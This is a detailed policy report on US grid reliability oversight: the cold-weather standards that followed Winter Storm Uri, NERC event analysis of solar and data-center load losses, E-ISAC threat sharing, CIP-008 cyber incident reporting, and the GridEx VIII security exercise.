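ERCOT's grid is isolated for legal reasons. FERC regulates the rates and terms of wholesale power sales and transmission in interstate commerce. Texas utilities kept their grid within the state, apart from small ties that operate under special arrangements, so most of that regulation does not apply to ERCOT.

The Texas grid is subject to section 215, which applies to users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system throughout the contiguous United States, whether or not their power crosses a state line. First and Faugust write that the first 83 standards FERC approved apply across the continental United States. NERC could therefore have required Texas power plants to prepare for cold, just as it required Texas utilities to take part in load shedding.

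| What would have helped in 2021 | Who could have required it |
|---|---|
| Power plants that work in the cold | NERC, with FERC's approval, or the state |
| More power plants | The state |
| Gas wells and processing plants that work in the cold | The state |
| Keeping power on at gas facilities during blackouts | NERC, with FERC's approval, or the state |

The second row mattered less than it might seem. ERCOT had 123,057 MW of installed capacity. Excluding wind and solar, which may produce little on a winter night, it had about 85,400 MW, well above the record winter demand of 69,871 MW. Texas would therefore have met a state requirement based only on installed capacity.

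Some grid operators run a capacity market, which pays plants to be available and can penalize those that aren't. ERCOT has none, so its plants earn money mainly by selling power and reserves. An owner who winterizes a plant can earn a great deal during a freeze, when prices are very high, but may wait years for the next one.

### Gas plants without gas

Natural gas comes out of the ground with water in it, which can freeze and block the equipment at the well. To prevent damage, some companies shut their wells before the cold arrived. On February 17, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half of January's average.

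Households needed more gas for heating at the same time, and many power plants had low priority for gas deliveries. Companies build pipelines mostly for customers who pay for firm service, which guarantees them space in the pipe. Many gas-fired plants buy cheaper service that the pipeline operator can interrupt, or have no firm contract for the gas itself.

Without enough gas, power plants produced less electricity, and ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect more customers. Some of those customers were gas facilities that supplied power plants, so the blackouts reduced the gas supply further. FERC and NERC recommended that utilities protect such facilities when disconnecting customers. They also wanted to bar grid operators from using these facilities for demand response, in which customers agree to cut their consumption when power is short.

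The load shedding worsened a gas shortage that had already begun. Wells began to fail around February 7, eight days before ERCOT's first order to shed load. A rule to keep power flowing to gas facilities would have stopped the power cuts from reducing gas supply further, but it would not have kept the wells from freezing.

The gas and electricity industries disagree about who should pay for a more reliable supply. *Electric sector needs firm gas supply to protect grid reliability* (Wilden, 2026) reports the gas industry's argument that power plants need firm contracts. Pipelines cannot be expected to hold space that nobody has paid for, but a firm contract for pipeline space does not help when wells fail to deliver gas.

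### The warning of 2011

Ten years before Uri, a freeze in Texas and the Southwest knocked out power plants and gas wells and caused blackouts. FERC and NERC recommended detailed measures to prepare plants for winter. NERC started a project to write a cold-weather standard but dropped it in 2013, after ranking extreme weather as a low priority. It relied instead on voluntary guidance, and its regional entities reminded plant owners of the guidance at workshops every year.

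Cold weather threatened the grid again in 2014 and 2018. According to FERC and NERC, unplanned outages built up to 65,622 MW during Uri, more than four times the 14,702 MW in 2011.

To prevent the disaster, a standard in 2013 would have had to make owners prove that their plants could run in the cold. Only about 7% of ERCOT's units had no winterization plan in 2021, so most owners would already have met a standard that merely required a plan, and their plants would have frozen anyway.

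The first mandatory rule concerned plans and grew out of the inquiry into the 2018 event. NERC filed it after Uri but before the inquiry into Uri was finished. FERC approved it in August 2021, but it did not take effect until April 2023, more than five years after the 2018 event.

### From a plan to a plant that runs

NERC went further with EOP-012, a standard for the owners and operators of power plants. It has needed three versions:

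| Standard | FERC approval | In force | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2 | August 2021 | April 2023 | Owners must have a cold-weather plan |
| EOP-012-1 | February 2023 | Replaced before it took effect | Plants must be able to run at a set temperature, or owners must plan how to fix them |
| EOP-012-2 | June 2024 | October 2024 | Clearer duties and deadlines, with exemptions that mentioned cost |
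| EOP-012-3 | September 2025 | October 2025 | Tighter exemptions, which enforcement staff must check |

An owner calculates the set temperature from local hourly temperature readings for every December, January and February since 2000. Only 0.2% of those readings fall below it. Those three months have about 2,170 hours, so on average the temperature is below that level for a little over four hours a year.

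But those hours come close together. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* gives the example of Knoxville, Tennessee, during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. The temperature was below the limit for about five hours, rose slightly, and then fell below it for another 20, nearly six average winters' worth of such hours. A plant could meet the standard and still fail when customers need it most, which is why an engineer at EPRI, the power industry's research institute, recommends treating the limit as a minimum.

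A plant that enters service on or after October 1, 2027, must be able to run for 12 hours at its set temperature in a 20-mile-per-hour wind. An older plant only has to be able to run at its set temperature, and if it cannot, its owner must plan a fix. If any covered plant freezes at or above its set temperature, the owner must find the cause and plan a repair. Plants that do not normally have to run below 32°F are exempt from these duties.

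FERC approved the second version but objected to how easily owners could avoid it. An owner could declare a "constraint" that ruled out a repair, and the text did not define "reasonable cost" or "good business practices." FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024) gave NERC nine months to replace these phrases with terms an auditor could check. NERC also had to confirm that each declaration was valid, review declarations more often, shorten repair deadlines and approve any extension in advance. FERC was impatient because it believed the industry had known about the problem since at least 2011.

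NERC's board used Rule 321, its fallback for unanswered directives, to finish the third version of the standard in 2025. That version removes the wording about cost from the definition of a constraint and requires a review of each exemption every 36 months. Owners have 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new equipment. An owner who began a four-year plan when the standard took effect would finish in October 2029, more than eight years after Uri.

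Owners of conventional plants do not appear to be using exemptions widely so far. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) reports that most claims came from wind and solar plants, whose owners cited a lack of commercially viable solutions. The likely reasons are ice on turbine blades and snow on solar panels. About 3% of winter capacity was under a corrective action plan. This low share is reassuring if owners calculated their temperatures correctly, but NERC wants to check the figures in parts of the South, where an error could leave a plant that needs work unidentified.

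### The winters since Uri

Outages have remained large, but blackouts have become smaller or disappeared:

| Event | Generation unavailable at the peak (MW) | Customers disconnected on operators' orders (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 | 23,418 |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 | 5,400 |
| Arctic events, January 2025 | 71,022 | None |
| Fern and Gianna, early 2026 | Comparable to January 2025 | None |

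The generation figures come from later reviews and cover different areas, so they are a poor guide to how well plants performed. Uri's total is for Texas and the south central states, Elliott's is for the much larger Eastern Interconnection, and the January 2025 figure includes both the Eastern and Texas interconnections.

FERC, NERC and the regional entities published their joint review of the early 2026 storms in September 2026. FERC describes the outages as similar in size to those of January 2025, with improvements over earlier storms. The headline of Howland (2026), *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, is more optimistic. The two accounts may differ because they use different earlier winters for comparison.

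The review credits NERC's cold-weather standards, but also earlier starts for generators, better preparation, lessons from past storms and emergency orders from the US Secretary of Energy. FERC's summary does not say how much each contributed. Power Magazine reported that NERC's chief executive, James Robb, told Congress that the storm was also less cold than forecasters had first expected and that closed schools and businesses had reduced demand. Batteries had also helped in January 2025, Utility Dive reported.

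The timing also makes it hard to credit the latest standard, EOP-012-3, which took effect between the last two winters in the table. Outages stayed about the same, but most of the standard's deadlines had not arrived, so this is not evidence that it failed. NERC's own analysis of the previous winter, the first with EOP-012 in force, found that forced outages were "consistent with historical performance".

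The evidence that winterization itself works is better. MISO's surveys show that much more of its generating capacity can now run below 0°F. MISO lost about 21,000 MW of generation to cold weather in both Uri and Elliott, but about 9,000 MW in January 2025. In Texas, outages among plants other than wind and solar peaked above 30,000 MW during Uri but stayed near 8,000 to 10,000 MW in three later storms. The first of those storms, in January 2024, came nine months before EOP-012 took effect.

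By then, Texas had its own rule requiring owners of power plants and transmission lines to prepare for extreme weather. By October 2025, ERCOT had inspected power plants 2,646 times and transmission facilities 1,433 times under the rule. The state rule is therefore a more plausible cause of the early improvement in Texas than EOP-012, although the later storms were also milder than Uri. A better test would compare how often the same plants failed at the same temperature and wind speed before and after their owners installed new protection.

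ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that ERCOT issued no emergency alert, did not ask customers to save power and had no systemwide outages during the storm. Grid operators elsewhere declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level. The Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders. Robb called the storm a near miss and warned that a larger, longer or colder one might have ended differently.

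### The gas gap after five years

NERC has done what it can from the electricity side. EOP-011-4, which FERC approved in 2024, requires grid companies to give priority to keeping critical gas facilities powered when they disconnect customers manually. The rule covers only facilities that someone has identified, so it depends on gas companies and utilities exchanging accurate lists.

FERC does regulate interstate gas pipelines, and in May 2026 it issued a rule on the information they publish. From January 2027, pipelines must post how much gas each directly connected power plant has scheduled, and when they announce an emergency, they must say which places are affected. This will help grid operators see which plants may run short of gas. FERC took 41 months after Winter Storm Elliott to issue the rule, and left weatherization of gas facilities out of it.

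FERC and NERC had recognized in 2021 that a NERC standard could not fill this gap. For power plants, they recommended changes to NERC's standards. For gas facilities, they had to ask Congress, state legislatures and regulators to require winter preparations, and ask gas companies to act voluntarily in the meantime.

A 2021 Texas law directed the state's Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, to require weatherization of gas facilities that supply power plants. The commission adopted its rule in 2022. But in most of North America, freeze protection for gas facilities was still voluntary when NERC published its winter assessment in November 2025.

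Proposals for a national gas reliability body have made little progress. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2021 would have let FERC certify a reliability organization for energy pipelines, much as it certified NERC for the grid, but Congress did not pass it. A body limited to pipelines would not have covered much of the problem during Uri, when the gas shortage began at the wells. After Winter Storm Elliott, FERC and NERC called for legislation to set reliability rules for the gas facilities that the grid depends on.

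The gas industry can point to some improvement without such a body. During Fern, production in the 48 contiguous states fell by about 13% at its lowest point, compared with 28% during Uri, and recovered quickly. Gas from storage met 30% of demand over ten days. But for several days New England's gas-fired plants all relied on deliveries of liquefied natural gas, so a late shipment could have disrupted the region's electricity supply.

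NERC also still has no control over the supply of power plants. In its January 2026 long-term assessment, NERC found that 13 of 23 areas in North America could have trouble meeting demand over the next five years. FERC expects more generation in the winter of 2026–27 than a year earlier, but a smaller margin for error because demand from data centers is growing, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026).

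## Learning from disturbances without punishment

FERC and NERC learned from the 2011 freeze why power plants fail in the cold, but the first binding rule took effect twelve years later. NERC also studies much smaller failures through an event analysis program in which companies examine their own mistakes and share what they find. How candid the companies are depends partly on whether NERC's enforcement staff can use the reports against them.

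### Which events qualify

Companies must report certain events to NERC and the Department of Energy within 24 hours, or by the end of the next business day if that is later, as ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting* explains. These notices are short. The analysis that may follow is voluntary, and NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) sorts the events into five categories:

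| Category | Examples of qualifying events |
|---|---|
| 1 | Three or more facilities fail together in a way their design should have prevented; a control center loses monitoring for 30 minutes; inverter-based plants stop supplying 500 MW or more |
| 2 | At least 300 MW of customers lose power unintentionally for more than 15 minutes; an IROL violation lasts longer than allowed |
| 3 | An unintended loss of 2,000 MW or more of load or generation |
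| 4 | An unintended loss of 5,001 to 9,999 MW |
| 5 | An unintended loss of 10,000 MW or more |

The 2003 blackout would be in Category 5. But FirstEnergy's alarm failure would probably have qualified for Category 1 even if no line had touched a tree, because it hampered the operators for well over 30 minutes. The program can therefore find a fault like this before it contributes to a blackout.

The company proposes a category and notifies its regional entity, and the two may meet to plan the work. The company then writes a brief report. For events in Category 3 or above, the company or a joint team also writes a full analysis of the sequence of events, the causes and the corrective actions. If other companies could learn from the event, the company drafts a "lesson learned", which NERC's staff and technical groups review before publication. NERC and the regional entity then close the event.

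*Reliability 201* (Penney, 2024), a Texas RE training course, works through a typical small event. Lightning struck a line, and its relays correctly took it out of service, but relays at two other stations also opened lines that had no fault. One of these relays was set to be too sensitive. The engineer who chose its settings in 2002 had since retired, and nobody could reconstruct the reasoning. The other relay was wired incorrectly because its design was wrong, and the error got past both a reviewer and the start-up tests.

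NERC gives each cause a code so it can count how often, for instance, design errors get past a reviewer at different companies. The usefulness of the codes depends on the quality of the reports. According to Penney, 60% of cause analyses identified how a part failed, such as relay contacts that would not close, but not the physical reason, such as dirt on the contacts.

### Confidential reports and anonymous lessons

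Texas RE does not publish reports on minor events, but it looks for trends in them and for lessons it can share anonymously. NERC asks for enough detail to make a lesson useful to others but excludes confidential information. It also leaves out details about a vendor's product unless someone has first discussed them with the vendor. This makes vendors more willing to help, but other companies that own a defective model of relay need to know which model it is. NERC can pursue that separately.

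This discretion is meant to encourage companies to be "self-critical", as NERC's *Event Analysis* puts it. A company that expects a penalty will have its lawyers go over the report, and they are unlikely to volunteer that a reviewer missed a wiring error.

However, the program is not fully separate from enforcement. The procedures that NERC (2014) adopted require analysts studying a major blackout to refer all compliance issues to NERC's director of compliance, and they list compliance with the standards among an analysis team's usual subjects. NERC's rules also direct it to consider "event analysis experience" when it decides each year which risks its auditors should concentrate on. Government agencies can also ask for a company's reports, and a US company agrees to this by taking part in the program.

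FERC has encouraged some of this contact. When NERC adopted a more risk-based approach to enforcement, FERC (2015) told it to report on how that approach interacted with its analysis of grid events. There is a good argument for connecting the two, because auditors who know nothing about recent disturbances may spend their time on the wrong standards. Using event analysis to set audit priorities also does little harm to the company that reported a problem, since the priorities apply to everyone.

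If a specific violation is referred to the compliance director, however, the company's own account may help build a case against it. Companies thus have the least protection after the largest failures. NERC also relies least on voluntary cooperation after those failures, because it and FERC lead the analysis and companies must hand over data on request. The arrangement is reasonable, but a company with a serious violation still has a reason to keep its voluntary report short, and nobody can measure how much companies leave out.

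### Solar plants that misread a fault

On August 16, 2016, smoke and flames from the Blue Cut fire in Southern California caused more than a dozen short circuits on high-voltage lines. Relays correctly cleared them within a fraction of a second, but after the most serious one, solar plants over a wide area stopped supplying about 1,200 MW.

NERC's investigators found two main causes. Inverters supplying about 700 MW disconnected because the fault briefly distorted the voltage waveform, which led them to calculate that the grid's frequency had fallen below 57 Hz when it had stayed above 59.8 Hz. Most of the other inverters paused because the voltage dropped below 90% of normal, and some were slow to resume.

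In June 2017 NERC published its report and issued an alert asking plant owners to make their inverters wait before reacting to an apparent change in frequency. That October another California fire, Canyon 2, cut solar output by about 900 MW. No inverter disconnected because of a false frequency reading this time, so the alert and the manufacturers' changes seem to have fixed that problem. But inverters still paused at low voltage, and some disconnected because of very short voltage spikes, which the first alert had not covered.

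NERC followed up with a second alert and a voluntary guideline in 2018. PJM and its stakeholders approved voluntary ride-through guidelines of their own in 2019. Texas then had two similar events near Odessa:

| Date | Event | Solar power lost (MW, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| August 16, 2016 | Blue Cut fire, California | 1,200 |
| October 9, 2017 | Canyon 2 fire, California | 900 |
| May 9, 2021 | Fault at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, Texas | 1,100 |
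| June 4, 2022 | Another fault near Odessa | 1,700 |

About 850 MW of conventional generation also shut down in the 2022 event, bringing the total close to the largest sudden loss that Texas grid operators plan for. NRECA's *NERC IBR and DER Disturbances Overview and Resources* (2024), a guide for rural electric cooperatives, cites NERC's finding of "many systemic performance issues with the inverter-based fleet".

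A voluntary guideline was a weak remedy because owners had to pay for changes that mainly benefited others. Many smaller plants were not on NERC's registry. In November 2022, FERC ordered NERC to register them, and Texas RE's *IBR Registration* (2025) gives May 2026 as the completion date. In October 2023, FERC issued Order 901, which led to the ride-through standard PRC-029. The order called for so many standards that FERC let NERC file them in three groups. NERC filed the first group in November 2024 and the second, with five more standards, a year later.

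### Data centers that left together

The next warning concerned customers instead of generators. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Many faults disappear by themselves, so utilities set equipment to try reconnecting a line automatically, but each attempt on this line renewed the fault. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, counts six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid.

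The data centers, not the utility, had disconnected the load. Data centers have backup supplies that take over when the voltage drops, and battery systems typically return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centers also count the dips, and after a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. In Virginia the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours.

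In the NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. Both sides had sensible reasons for their settings. The utility wanted to restore its line quickly, and the data centers wanted to protect their computers from an unreliable supply. The grid's operators had not anticipated how the two schemes would interact.

The disturbance was easily managed. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and the local voltage rose to 7% above normal, so operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC advised grid companies to model large loads, study how much load a fault might disconnect and reconsider their automatic reconnection settings. It also recommended limits on how fast the data centers could return to the grid, since a sudden return of 1,260 MW could be as disruptive as the original loss.

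Another 1,500 MW or so disconnected from the grid in the same area on February 17, 2025, less than six weeks after NERC published this advice. Utilities could not have done much to follow it in that time.

Cryptocurrency mines had similar problems. Between late 2023 and early 2025, operators in Texas and the Eastern Interconnection recorded 25 losses of 100 to 400 MW each. In January 2026, NERC (2026) announced a second incident review, which attributed such losses to the mines' sensitivity to low voltage during faults that relays had cleared normally. The review also covered the mines' protection schemes, cooling systems and return to the grid.

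The largest loss came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026. After a mechanical failure on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, relays correctly disconnected the line, but 2,970 MW of data center load switched to backup generation, according to preliminary findings that PJM and the local utility, Dominion, presented in August. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW of data centers to disconnect.

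Total demand across PJM fell by about 3,800 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The two waves add up to slightly more, possibly because some load had already returned. Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives a lower figure of roughly 3,000 MW, close to the size of the first wave alone. PJM reduced generation and brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC allows.

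The chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centers were too sensitive and disconnected too early. PJM described a single fault this time, so the counting schemes from 2024 are a less likely explanation, and changing them might not have prevented the loss. The second wave is also a concern because it shows that one group of data centers can cause another to disconnect even if only power lines link them.

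### Alerts

When NERC needs companies to act before it has a standard, it can issue an alert at one of three levels:

| Level | Name | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry advisory | Nothing; the alert only gives information |
| 2 | Recommendation | Report what they have done about the advice |
| 3 | Essential action | Report what they have done about measures that NERC considers essential; NERC's board must approve the alert first |

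Recipients must reply to alerts at the two higher levels, but they do not have to follow the advice. NERC still learns from the replies who has acted and who has not, which is useful evidence if it later proposes a standard. It issued its first Level 3 alert in May 2023, for cold weather, and issued others for inverter-based plants in May 2025 and computational loads in May 2026.

The last of these followed much preparation. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) describes a two-day conference in February and more than 800 comments on a draft guideline. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, called the alert an "incremental step". Companies had until August 3 to reply, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), and the 3,800 MW loss came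 12 days before that deadline.

### Assessments

NERC also publishes regular assessments of the whole grid. The *State of Reliability*, published each June, reviews the previous year. Seasonal assessments cover the coming summer or winter, and the long-term assessment covers the next ten years.

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) combines mandatory data on power plants, lines and relay errors with the voluntary reports from event analysis, so a company that does not analyze its failures leaves a gap in the national data. According to the American Public Power Association, the 2025 edition counted more than 45,000 MW of new inverter-based capacity in 2024 and warned that existing models did not accurately represent the rapid changes in demand at large computing sites. When FERC ordered standards for computational loads in July 2026, it cited the 2026 edition and both incident reviews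 as evidence that these loads had already disturbed the grid.

The long-term assessment has more direct political effects because it shows states and companies where power may run short. The January 2026 edition projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224,000 MW over ten years. NERC calculates its figures from data the regions submit, and an error can change an area's risk rating. The 2024 edition rated the MISO area high risk, but MISO's independent market monitor objected that the underlying capacity figures were wrong. NERC acknowledged an error and issued a corrected edition in July 2025, which lowered the rating to elevated risk.

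NERC deserves credit for the correction, but made it about seven months after publication and only after an outsider pressed for it. Demand forecasts are harder to check than capacity figures. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build only one data center, so a total based on regional forecasts can count the same project more than once. The assessment is good evidence of which areas need attention, but weaker evidence of how many megawatts they will lack.

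### From warning to binding rule

NERC identified the immediate causes quickly in both chains of events. It published its findings about ten months after the Blue Cut fire and six months after the first large data center loss. The long delays came afterward:

| Step | Solar and other inverter-based plants | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| First major event | August 2016 | July 2024 |
| NERC's report on the cause | June 2017 | January 2025 |
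| First alert that required a reply | June 2017 | September 2025 |
| FERC's order to write standards | October 2023 | July 2026 |
| FERC's approval of a ride-through standard | July 2025 | None yet |
| Ride-through standard in force | October 2026 | None yet |

The rule for inverter-based plants took ten years, and FERC ordered NERC to write it only after more than seven of them had passed. NERC spent much of that time issuing alerts and guidelines. This approach was defensible in 2017, when engineers were still discovering new ways for inverters to fail and a standard might have covered little beyond false frequency readings. It became much harder to defend after the 2021 event in Texas, which repeated a known pattern despite years of guidance.

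For data centers, the same stage took two years. NERC had the precedent of the solar plants, and data center load was growing too fast for NERC to rely on guidance. The US Secretary of Energy had also asked FERC in October 2025 to consider rules on connecting large loads. But as late as March 2025, Bauer listed whether NERC should register these sites at all among the unresolved questions.

The standards that NERC filed in November 2026 do not yet require data centers to ride through faults. PRC-029 came into force three years after Order 901. If an equivalent standard for data centers takes as long after FERC's July 2026 order, it will come into force in mid-2029, five years after the first 1,500 MW loss. The largest loss more than doubled in the first two of those five years.

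PJM may be able to act sooner because it can set conditions for loads that have not yet connected. It has given that work to its planning committee, and David Souder, a PJM executive, told members that the requirements need to be in place before the load arrives.

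## Sharing threats and rehearsing attacks

Warnings about attacks have to travel much faster than lessons about equipment faults such as a badly wired relay, because an attacker who gets into one utility can try the same method on another within hours. These warnings go through the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC has operated since 1999, several years before it gained the power to impose penalties. The center also runs GridEx, a large security drill held every two years.

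Michael Ball, the E-ISAC's chief executive, told Congress that the center had more than 1,900 member and partner organizations and that its members accounted for over 85% of the electricity meters in North America (*Testimony of Michael Ball*, 2025).

### What members send and what they get back

The E-ISAC wants companies to report anything suspicious, even if they know little about it yet. Its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) lists phishing emails, malware, odd logins and scans of company networks. It also lists physical incidents such as gunfire, stolen equipment, drones near a substation and strangers photographing a site. Members can post on a secure portal, with or without their names, or phone a watch desk at any hour.

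The center's analysts look for patterns across companies and send warnings and advice. They remove anything that identifies a company unless it agrees to be named. After a major incident, the center often holds a conference call for the whole industry within hours. An automated feed sends technical signs of an attack straight to members' security software. A company can also regularly submit a spreadsheet of its physical incidents and get a comparison with other companies.

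Small utilities probably gain the most from shared warnings. Manny Cancel, Ball's predecessor, told ASIS International (2024) that many state, local and cooperative utilities have limited cybersecurity capabilities. But sharing is voluntary, and a company can read the warnings without contributing any.

### Network data and government intelligence

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) avoids this problem by collecting data automatically. A participating utility installs a device just outside its corporate firewall (Municipal Information Network, 2025). The device sends encrypted data to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where analysts compare it with information from the government. They then alert the utility to possible malicious activity and suggest how to respond. The Department of Energy and the industry share the cost, and the E-ISAC manages the program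 (Department of Energy, *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness*).

The government's information makes the program worth joining. A utility may notice a connection from an unfamiliar address but have no way of knowing that a foreign intelligence service uses it. According to Ball, CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that seeks lasting access to US infrastructure, in October 2022. Microsoft and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not name the group publicly until May 2023. Ball made this claim while asking Congress to fund the program, but it is specific, and a seven-month lead is impressive.

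CRISP's participants serve more than 90% of US electricity customers, and other E-ISAC members receive some of its findings through the portal. Its main limitation is that it monitors business networks, not the control systems that open breakers and run power plants. The Department of Energy has announced a pilot to add data from those systems. E&E News' *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise* reports that some utilities have been uneasy about the program, which it calls one of the few government-linked efforts to scan private US networks.

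Network sensors cannot catch every attack. In the clearest example of an AI-enabled attack in Ball's testimony, North Korea has deployed thousands of IT workers who apply for remote jobs at North American companies, using invented identities, deepfakes and other AI tools. They often seek jobs with administrator access. Some E-ISAC members have received these applications, and the center has circulated the false identities and related network data. It advises companies to check backgrounds thoroughly, train recruiters to spot deepfakes and watch for unauthorized remote-access software.

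The center's 2026 guide has no separate category for AI-enabled attacks, which makes it harder for the center to measure how much attackers use AI. The missing category makes little difference to a company deciding whether to report a phishing email, since the company may not know whether the attacker used AI to write it.

### The firewall inside NERC

NERC also enforces the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, including those on access to control systems, software patches and recovery plans. Suppose an attacker gets in through a server that a utility forgot to patch. The utility's report of the attack could help other companies protect themselves, but it could also be evidence that the utility broke a CIP standard.

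NERC tries to resolve this conflict by separating the E-ISAC from its enforcement staff. Under a code of conduct, the center does no compliance reviews and does not disclose confidential or attributable information without the company's explicit consent. The separation is stricter than in NERC's event analysis program, but it does not extend to the center's head, Ball, who is also a senior vice president of NERC.

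There is little evidence on whether members trust the firewall. The center's broad membership shows that companies want its warnings, but it doesn't show that they share their own problems, and the center chose which members to quote praising it in its guide. Miller (2025) writes in *Four Years In* that some companies tell the E-ISAC only what the rules require, partly because they fear compliance investigations and leaks. As a former NERC auditor who now runs a security firm, Miller is well placed to hear such worries, but he does not say how many companies do this.

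Miller told E&E News that the E-ISAC "could be much, much more if it wasn't part of NERC." Moving the E-ISAC into a separate company, as WECC did with its reliability coordinator, would probably reassure companies more than a code of conduct, because they cannot check for themselves whether NERC's staff follow it. But a separate center would need its own funding, and companies would still worry about leaks.

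### Seventeen reports in five years

Companies must report some cyber incidents whether or not they trust the E-ISAC. Before 2021, the rule covered only incidents that had compromised or disrupted a task needed for reliability. No company reported one in 2015 or 2016, and Energy Policy Update (2018) quotes FERC's concern that the threshold "may understate the true scope" of the threat. FERC ordered NERC to include attempted attacks, and FERC (2019) approved the wider standard, CIP-008-6, which took effect in January 2021.

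| | Voluntary sharing | Mandatory reporting under CIP-008-6 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Anything suspicious | Compromises of protected systems, and attempts to compromise them |
| Who receives it | The E-ISAC | The E-ISAC and CISA |
| Anonymity | Members can post without their names | NERC leaves names out of its public summary |
| If a company stays silent | No violation | A possible violation |

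A voluntary message does not satisfy the mandatory reporting rule, so a company that shares the details of an attack might reveal that it failed to file a required report. It then has to rely on the firewall to keep that information from NERC's enforcement staff.

NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts only 16 mandatory reports in the standard's first four years: two in 2021, eight in 2022 and three in each of the next two years. None involved a compromise serious enough to meet NERC's definition of a "reportable" incident. In 2025 there was one report, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

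The three reports from 2024 describe fairly ordinary events. One company received 20 alerts about failed logins that used the same username from addresses in Wyoming and Florida. Another had two waves of failed logins about a month apart, which locked users out and strained its help desk. At the third company, a firewall blocked a foreign address that was scanning the control network.

It is hard to believe that only three companies on the North American grid experienced anything like this in a year. NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* offers a likely explanation for the low number. A study that NERC and the regional entities began in 2021 found that companies could use subjective criteria to decide what counted as an attempt, and most left part of that decision to their staff. The wider rule had not materially changed the number of reports.

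This is strong evidence that the reports miss many attempted attacks, but not that companies are hiding successful ones. Ball testified that no cyberattack had ever caused a loss of customer load in North America. But an intruder like Volt Typhoon could be inside a network without having caused an outage, because it tries to stay hidden in case it later wants to cause damage.

NERC has been slow to fix the rule. In late 2022 it asked for comments on a revision, but NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team Meeting* (2025) shows that the drafters were still preparing documents for posting in July 2025. Miller notes that the project was on a low-priority track. The right reporting threshold is also hard to choose, because a rule that covered every failed login would send the E-ISAC more reports than it could handle.

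### GridEx VIII

GridEx simulates attacks on the grid to see how companies and governments respond. "We actually do try to break the grid," Cancel said of the exercise. The American Public Power Association reported that the eighth GridEx took place on November 18 and 19, 2025, followed by an executive session on November 20.

SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) reports that 378 organizations and more than 28,000 people participated. That was 50% more organizations than in 2023, but RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* (2024) describes the 2023 total of 252 as the lowest in a decade, so part of the increase was a recovery. Graham, the chief security officer of a North Dakota power cooperative, says companies can use GridEx to meet some of their testing duties under the CIP standards. But one standard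 requires companies to test their response plans at least every 15 months, so they also need their own exercises between GridEx years.

During the first two days, players take part from their own workplaces. The SANS Institute explains that organizers near Washington send them a series of messages describing what has gone wrong. The players then work through their response plans and practice sharing information inside and outside their companies.

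The 2025 scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state that combined cyberattacks, physical attacks on substations, drones and disrupted telecommunications. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that it also included a sporting event and military threats. The loss of telecommunications was realistic, because a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon had compromised nine US telecommunications companies in late 2024.

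In the executive session, drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station, which led to extensive load shedding, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*. NERC published its lessons from the exercise on March 2, 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* gives three main recommendations:

- Military installations should work with the industry to establish how much they depend on the grid and what could go wrong.
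- Reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group led by chief executives that works with the federal government, should improve how they communicate in a large emergency.
- The US and Canadian governments should identify technology that utilities can legally use against drones and clarify what help they would provide.

The last recommendation reflects a gap in legal authority. US aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, and regulators allow very few exceptions for intercepting one. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, told Utility Dive that utilities can only deal with a drone once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late." An executive at an airspace security firm said a defense law signed in December 2025 had given state and local police more power to act, but utilities would still have to call them.

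### The same weakness in three exercises

Communication problems have come up in each of the last three exercises. After GridEx VI in 2021, NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event* called for better coordination with natural gas providers. The American Public Power Association reported that the recommendations from GridEx VII in 2023 included better ways to send critical data between control centers. In the 2025 exercise, the problem was communication between reliability coordinators and the coordinating council.

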